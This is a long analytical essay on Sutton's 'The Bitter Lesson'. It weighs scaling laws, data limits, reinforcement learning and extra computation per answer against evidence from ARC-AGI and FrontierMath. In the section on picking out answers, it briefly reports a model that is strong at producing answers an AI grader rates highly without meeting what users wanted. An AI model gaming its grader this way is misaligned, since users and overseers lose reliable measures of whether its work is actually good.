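In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, the methods that worked best in the end were general ones that can use more and more computation. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In his account, researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If it did, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project lasts. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and gets in the way, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes it.

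Sutton's speech recognition example begins with a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of hidden states. Each state has set probabilities of producing certain sounds and of leading to each possible next state, and the program calculates which chain most probably produced the recording. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, and that deep learning later did much better with even less human knowledge and even more computation.

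Sutton's account slightly simplifies the early history. Harpy, which met DARPA's target in 1976, searched a single large network of states, but its designers had built a grammar and the pronunciations of about a thousand words into that network. The later trend does fit his account. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* describes how older systems first converted sound into hand-designed measurements, whereas wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, learned its own from the raw recording. Facebook trained it on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech, after which ten minutes of transcribed speech was enough to produce a usable recogniser.

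Early vision programs looked for edges, tube-like shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed summaries of small patches of a picture. Sutton says that modern networks use none of these, only convolution and a few similar assumptions. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position. Converting one 32 by 32 grid of numbers into another takes about a million parameters if every connection has its own, but a 3 by 3 filter needs only nine. This saving relies on the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

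More data can replace even that assumption. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch draw on information from every other. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were trained on 1.3 million images, but set new records when trained on more than 300 million. Yan's *Bias is the Absence of Data* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that most methods that stop helping at scale are "extra training data in disguise".

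The case for general learning methods differs from the hardware-alone thesis because it also depends on new ideas about method. Hidden Markov models, backpropagation and the transformer were all major ideas of this kind. Sutton writes that built-in knowledge lost because massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He wants researchers to stop building in what they know about space or objects and work on methods that can discover it, which he considers more valuable research.

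Readers often took a stronger claim from Sutton's essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, and notes that if it were true, the only work left would be to gather more data and computing power. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) thinks language models work because of the amount of human data, not only the computation. She separates a "soft" reading of Sutton, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, from the "hard" reading that scale is enough. She suspects that few language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading.

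Even on the soft reading, as the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out, Sutton doesn't say whether general methods "ultimately" win in five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method, run on 1997 hardware, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. AI chips have recently provided about 30% more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, a five-year project ends with not quite four times as much computation for the same money, compared with ten times on Moravec's trend. The premise that computation rapidly gets cheaper has therefore weakened, although rising budgets have hidden this from people who work at large companies.

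### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thought that people had moved their ingenuity to other parts of the work and stopped counting it. One example was convolution, since a network that had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would, he wrote, cost many orders of magnitude more to train. He also described a road-sign network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour under different lighting. A team could teach a network the same thing by collecting and labelling enough pictures, but Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because the labels would contain the knowledge that the programmers had declined to write down.

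Brooks also objected to the resources this approach requires. He wrote that huge training runs were moving AI research out of the reach of university departments, that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain, and that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip had stretched from one year to twenty. AI chips improved much faster than that estimate, and the year after Brooks wrote, the Vision Transformer worked without convolution, though it needed a few hundred million training images. Despite both developments, his main objection still holds, because a fair comparison has to include the people who design the architecture and prepare the data, and Sutton's essay leaves them out.

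Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, raised a different objection to Sutton's argument in "Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?" (April 2019). He agreed that researchers can build in very little human knowledge when they have enough data, but argued that they need it to fill the gaps when data are scarce. He considered Go a special case because a perfect simulator can generate unlimited games. A self-driving car has no such simulator and keeps encountering situations that were rare or absent in its training. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states the general rule that smaller samples and harder problems require stronger built-in assumptions.

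Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles interact, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build the known symmetries into the network. Without those symmetries, learning seems to take much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. If the increase is exponential, cheaper chips won't help much, for the same reason that they didn't help with Block's table.

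In another reply from 2019, Floris den Hengst defended hand-built systems by comparing them to a telescope, because they show early what a machine could do at a narrow task. He thought they had also helped the field win funding and datasets. That seems historically right, and it is compatible with Sutton's view that such systems get replaced.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people who regard large language models as the best confirmation of "The Bitter Lesson". In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that the models use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a method built on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

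Sutton argues that language models lack feedback on what they say. A program that predicts the weather can compare its prediction with the actual weather. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote, but its basic training gives it no way to check whether what it says to a user is right. Its parameters also don't change when the user's reply differs from what it predicted. Sutton thinks a system without a goal has no standard of right or wrong to learn from, so it can't learn continually the way every mammal does.

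Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why a model shouldn't be trained on text first and then learn from experience, since models trained on text had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning, where a machine can calculate the consequences, but that the physical world has to be learned through contact with it. He conceded that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked in.

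That claim extrapolates from past cases, and elsewhere in the conversation he called the lesson an empirical observation about one period that need not hold for the next seventy years. His remark about how networks generalise is more damaging to the hardware-alone thesis. He said that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but nothing in the procedure makes it choose a solution that also works on new ones. When networks do generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did.

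Sutton and Rogers share some doubts but recommend opposite remedies. Rogers argues that chess was always a misleading model, because somebody has to write every useful text. She compares selecting training data to raise particular test scores with the old practice of writing rules by hand. Sutton wants to do without human contributors, but Rogers thinks a system that models human knowledge will always need people to contribute it, and should therefore reward them.

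### A formula for the error

Researchers can measure how the error falls as training gets bigger. A standard scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the average error per token on text the network has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the reducible error, with A/N^a due to too few parameters and B/D^b due to too little text.

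Training compute, in FLOP, is roughly

C = 6ND.

The factor of 6 is the usual two FLOP per parameter for each token, plus about four for backpropagation.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential laws of this kind for language models in 2020. They advised developers with ten times more computation to use about 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with roughly the same computation but with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the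 step size, which Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each training run. This mistake in method led developers to use a lot of computation inefficiently for two years.

DeepMind's formula needed correcting too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and could not reproduce the published constants from them. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

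With these values and the best division of computation between parameters and text, the reducible error falls in proportion to

C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.178).

Halving it therefore takes about 49 times as much computation (2^(1/0.178)), with seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text. (The uncorrected constants give about 90 times.) Training compute grew fourfold per year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and at that rate a 49-fold increase takes just under three years. If the budget stays constant and chips improve by 30% a year, it takes about 15 years.

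By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total error is 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. A well-balanced model with 49 times the computation, slightly more than GPT-4's, would halve the reducible error and bring the total to 1.90. In terms of perplexity, Chinchilla's uncertainty at each step is equivalent to a choice among about 7.2 equally likely tokens. The larger model would reduce that to 6.7, and a perfect predictor to 6.2.

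E depends on the network's input data. Matthias Vigl applied the same formula to networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider, and found that giving them more of the low-level measurements lowered E. Extra computation could then bring the error down to this new limit. Computation alone can't recover information that the instruments never recorded or the programmers discarded.

### What a lower error does not tell

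Even a fall as small as 7.2 to 6.7 may reflect the difference between a curiosity and a useful assistant, because L is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. One wrong step may ruin a long proof yet hardly affect the average.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that tests which accept only perfect answers can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, and that many of the jumps disappear when the tests give partial credit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the network gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is q¹⁰, which is 3% when q is 0.7, 35% when q is 0.9 and 90% when q is 0.99. This explains how such jumps can arise, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because people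 usually want the whole answer right, and the forecaster would have to know in advance how q will change for each kind of task.

OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also reported an abrupt change on a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the result. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 did very well.

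### The supply of text

Under the formula, developers need more text as well as more computation. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so an ordinary large training run was already using about an eighth of the estimated stock.

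The corrected formula gives a similar date. The best-sized network for 300 trillion tokens has about 22 trillion parameters and takes about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, some eighty times as much as Grok 4. If training computation grows fourfold per year, a company would reach that in 2028. After that, more parameters would still lower the formula's first term, but the second would stop falling. The agreement is only rough, because this calculation applies the formula far beyond the range of the models it was derived from.

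Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit then fades and is mostly gone by sixteen repetitions. Developers also train on model-written text, which works best when a program can check it. Video is plentiful but may lack the information a task requires. In a 2026 post from Brown University, a vision researcher argues that even huge amounts of ordinary two-dimensional video don't record enough about contact between hand and object to teach a robot fine manipulation.

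### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning offers a way around the shortage of training data, because the model generates its own. It attempts a problem many times, a verifier grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to produce most of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming, where machines can check answers.

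The best public measurements of its returns come from Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question in 2025. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s).

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, M is the ceiling, H is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and s sets the steepness. If s is 1, ten times H gives 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times H gives 99%. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, the curve predicted the later part. The team used its experiments to assemble ScaleRL, a training recipe that combined good choices of objective, numerical precision and several other details.

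Many details of a training recipe affected only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself, and a larger starting model had a higher one. The ceiling matters for the hardware-alone thesis because a laboratory with an inferior recipe could multiply its computation and still finish below a rival with a better recipe.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic about the returns. In 2025 he measured the slopes on OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models. By his reading, ten thousand times more reinforcement learning raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that a gain like the step between GPT generations would need about a million times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford the early increases because reinforcement learning was then a tiny part of the cost of training,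 but xAI was already spending about as much on it for Grok 4 as on learning from text.

Ord also gave a reason to expect poor returns. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, while a model that writes a 10,000-token solution and learns only whether it was right receives at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it receives an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord's slopes are weak evidence about current methods because they come from charts of old models with no numbers on the computation axis, but his point about information applies to any method that marks only the final answer. Developers can reduce the problem by marking intermediate steps, if someone can say what a good step looks like. Rogers notes that Sutskever thinks this stage of training already needs more knowledge engineering than learning from text does.

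### What the larger runs have delivered

Despite these doubts about returns, models' measured abilities have kept rising. Albanie describes the work of METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. In early 2024 the best model completed about half of the software tasks that take a person five minutes. By late 2025 the best model completed about half of those that take 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR says its tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

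Progress in mathematics was even faster. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Rogers warned earlier that OpenAI once had privileged access to FrontierMath's data, and that outsiders should be cautious about any score from a closed system.

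These results refute the prediction that training on text and rewards would stall at the level of 2023. They can't show that hardware caused the improvement, because between those dates developers also changed their data, their rewards and the time models spend on each answer. The results also come from the fields where verifiers are most common. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's argument that a purely generative model has no way to evaluate what it produces. A proof checker can provide that evaluation in mathematics, but most office work has no comparable tool.

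### How little people need

Brooks complained in 2019 that networks might need billions of examples to learn something that a person learns from a handful. According to the scaling law, a network trained on only the hundred million words that a child hears by the early teens, or about 130 million tokens, would have an error of 4.1 even with infinitely many parameters. That error is equivalent to choosing among 58 tokens at each step, and a bigger machine wouldn't reduce it without more text.

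The formula describes only one family of methods, however. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, invites researchers to do better with at most a hundred million words. The strongest entries changed the architecture, the objective or the data. In the second year, the organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. No entry has come near a teenager's command of language.

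Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that children learn from a large amount of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text alone is not enough, and that machines must learn from video how the world behaves. But people born blind grow up just as intelligent without this visual data, so its quantity can't fully explain human intelligence.

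Inborn abilities of the kind Zador described may be part of it. If so, Welling's rule also applies to people, and evolution did the design work that researchers now do by trial and error.

### Disagreement about what to do next

Sara Hooker, former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in "On the Slow Death of Scaling" (2025) that developers can no longer rely on the relationship between computation and performance. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones. For example, her former lab's Aya Vision, with 8 billion parameters, did better across many languages than a Llama model eleven times its size. Many of the parameters in a large network are redundant, and developers can remove most of them after training with little loss in performance. She attributes the small models' success to better data, better architectures and better training after the first stage, and expects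 more improvement from these than from size.

Comparing models by their number of parameters exaggerates her case. Llama 3, another of her examples, had 8 billion parameters and beat the older Falcon, which had 180 billion. But Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by C = 6ND the smaller model took about a fifth as much computation, not a twentieth. Small models also often learn from the outputs of larger ones, and the larger models' computation isn't counted in the small models' totals. Her examples are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but they don't show whether the same improvements would help a bigger model even more.

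Sutskever had changed his emphasis by December 2024, when he told a conference that the current way of training on text would end because "we have but one internet". A year later he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He thinks the models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he does not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform them. LeCun goes further and considers language models the wrong starting point for human-level intelligence, however large they get.

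The heads of the big laboratories are more confident about scaling, but they also have a financial interest in it because they have hardware to pay for. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, a relationship that implies diminishing returns, though he presented it optimistically. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that scaling must go as far as possible because it will be at least a key component of a general AI, but that one or two more breakthroughs are probably necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February 2026 that he still believed his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. His list starts with raw computing power, but it also includes the quantity and quality of the data and an objective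 that keeps working at larger scales.

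## Spending more computation on each answer

The amount of computation a model uses on a question can still vary after training has fixed its parameters. A user with a hard problem can run the same model hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or let it write out thousands of steps of working before it answers. Neither method requires further training.

### Many independent attempts

Language models pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer every time. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

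1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. A hundred attempts then give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. If the chance per attempt is one in ten thousand, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success, and it takes 10,000 to reach 63%. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt succeeded. The best system then available fixed 43% with one attempt at each.

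If every fault had been equally hard, with a p of 0.159, five attempts would have reached 58%. The model needed 250 because faults vary in difficulty, and most extra attempts go to those it has already fixed or has almost no chance of fixing. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed mathematically in 2025 that the chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially as attempts increase, but the average failure rate over a whole test falls far more slowly if the test contains enough problems with a tiny p. In the DeepSeek experiment, each doubling of attempts raised the share of faults fixed by about five percentage points on average.

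In a later example, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro tried 48 research-level mathematics problems twice. It solved six each time, but only eight different problems across both attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the expected total would have been about eleven.

### Picking out the right answer

A correct answer among 250 attempts is of little use if nobody can identify it. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts led directly to better results in programming and formal proofs, where a verifier can check each answer automatically. For ordinary mathematics questions, they had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of questions with at least one correct attempt from about 83% to 98%, but these methods picked a correct answer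 only about 41% of the time in both cases.

A majority vote fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

Software tests are better than a vote, but they sometimes pass faulty programs. Suppose a wrong program passes with probability f, and the user accepts the first program that passes. The chance that it is correct is

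p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If p and f are both 1%, an accepted answer has only about a one in two chance of being correct. That chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a bigger computer can't improve it. Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues used this argument in 2024 against the hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying more often. Mathematicians can avoid the problem by using Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is practically zero.

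Most work has no check like this. Nobody can run a test on legal advice or a business plan, and if a second model does the grading, a search may find answers that the grader rates highly whether or not they are good. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems, bad at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing answers that score well with an AI grader. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect from this argument.

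Routine work also has to be right every time, and one lucky success among many attempts doesn't demonstrate that reliability. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announces a test that measures it, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 elementary questions.

### Longer chains of reasoning

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is. Writing 1,000 tokens of working before answering takes about a thousand times as much computation as giving a one-token answer, and each token can build on the ones before. The small addition network that Quirke and Barez studied got long carries wrong because it used only the two columns to the right of each digit. A network that wrote down each carry in turn would need only one column to the right, however long the numbers were. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal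 proved in 2023 that intermediate steps let a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

Long chains of reasoning also allow more errors, so a model has to detect its errors and backtrack. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, released in September 2024, to reason at length. The model's scores on a mathematics competition rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation it used per answer.

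In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using more computation at answer time with training a larger model. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, the extra computation could help more than making the model fourteen times larger, but it did little for the hardest problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases.

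### Puzzles designed to resist memorising

The ARC Prize foundation runs a series of tests based on an idea of François Chollet's. In 2019 Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, and published a set of puzzles to measure it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. A rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so storing the answers to old puzzles doesn't help with new ones.

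The examples do provide a partial verifier. A program that reproduces all of them is probably correct, although more than one rule may fit.

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first competition, in 2020, with a search that used no neural network. He wrote 142 operations on grids, such as cropping or recolouring, and had a computer try chains of up to four of them. There are about 400 million chains of four. His program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Allowing a fifth operation would multiply the number of chains by 142. At the price trend Moravec found in 1976, hardware would take nearly eleven years to improve by that factor.

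Other entrants used similar searches. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one entry got right. Chollet and his colleagues later concluded that brute force could solve a large share of a test they had intended to measure something else. Simply training larger language models helped much less. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, scored about 5% in 2024 when it answered directly.

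In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, combined the two approaches. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and kept those that produced the right grids. GPT-4o also revised the most promising programs that failed. This method solved about 50% of the puzzles in a public set, and each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points.

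OpenAI's o3 did much better in December 2024. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7%, at a cost ARC Prize first estimated at $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failures. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost of the larger run at roughly $2,000 per puzzle, multiplying $20 by 172 gives about $3,400, and ARC Prize later thought $30,000 more likely. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public puzzles.

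For its 2025 competition, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, which it described as "resistant to brute force", with the slogan "Scale is not enough". The best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90% on both at a "negligible cost per task". Chips provided perhaps 50% more computation per dollar than they had when o3 took the test, which explains very little of the fall in price. Most of the fall must have come from how companies trained the newer models, through both better methods and more training compute.

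Two small projects suggest that a suitable design can greatly reduce the computation needed. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and reports scoring 44% on the public puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searched through programs without a neural network, favoring short ones and trying promising operations first. They report scoring 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, similar to the third-best score of 2025 on the private puzzles at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Both results are self-reported and far below those of the leading models, and the designers chose their methods with these puzzles in mind.

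### Two scores for the same model

Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Each level is worth

(human actions / AI actions)²,

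up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine earns 1%. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

The squared penalty discourages trying moves at random, but computation between moves doesn't lower the score. A machine could therefore use an enormous amount of computing power and still get full marks.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same hidden games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, with the cost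 of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher, and cost less, with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. More reasoning effort also lowered the cost of the runs in most cases, presumably because a player that understands the game wastes fewer moves.

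OpenAI had found the same thing in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness used then deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

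Here a better design achieved what extra computation could not, though the settings contained no knowledge about the games. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software made for the test. Such software can raise a score by supplying human insight. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness built to contain as much human intelligence as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games. Another entry cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%, less than the 63.1% scored by an entry that cost $4,788.

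The harness doesn't explain everything, since Sol still did far worse than Astra with similar settings, though on a different set of games. Some of the progress between models may also be narrower than it looks. The Decoder reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, improved much less on a private set of similar puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says Astra's results don't prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

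### Open problems with a fixed budget

Mathematics is the best place to see what more computation per answer can achieve when the verifier is nearly perfect. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose conjectures whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 and 72 hours and no human help.

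GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other models solved none. At $300 per attempt, that comes to about $10,000 per solution. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various configurations, and it solved five conjectures in all:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
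| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. The additional $200,000 therefore bought three more solutions at about $67,000 each, nearly seven times the earlier price. (Some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, so the comparison is rough.)

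Repeated attempts help with problems like 548 and 571. If the true success rate is one in three, three attempts give a 70% chance of a solution. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and failed every time. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, 172 straight failures would happen only about 3% of the time.

Astra may have been better at mathematics than these figures suggest, because it had to write everything in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that filled 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

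By October 29, 2026, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Unlike a test with a fixed budget, a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more tries. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in 17.4 million lines of Lean that Anthropic later reduced to 76,000. If the claim holds up, this would be a proof that people could trust before anyone had read all of it.

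### Whether this is brute force

Chollet wrote in December 2024 that nobody could have reached o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more computation, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) still thought that general intelligence required new ideas, and attributed much of the recent gains to "refinement loops", in which a system tests an answer and revises it based on what went wrong.

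Greenblatt's experiment is some evidence against Chollet's first claim. GPT-4o's score rose from about 5% to about 50% when it made thousands of attempts. However, the two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and Greenblatt helped considerably by designing the prompts and the method for revising programs. If the gain of three points per doubling held from one attempt to 8,000, the extra attempts alone would account for nearly 40 points.

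But a blind search would need far more than 8,000 programs. A correct program might be 1,000 bits long, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. Since 8,000 is about 2¹³, the search supplied the equivalent of thirteen bits. GPT-4o's learned guesses supplied most of the rest, though the rest is less than 987 bits because many different programs solve the same puzzle. Greenblatt's extra attempts were brute force in the ordinary sense, but they worked only because the model's guesses were already good. A proponent of computing power can reply that the good guesses also came from computation, during training.

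Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 looks even less like blind search. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, and says this remains true of brute-force methods. In another test, where Astra could run its own code, it worked out the rules of a maze game and then wrote ordinary search programs to find routes past the guards.

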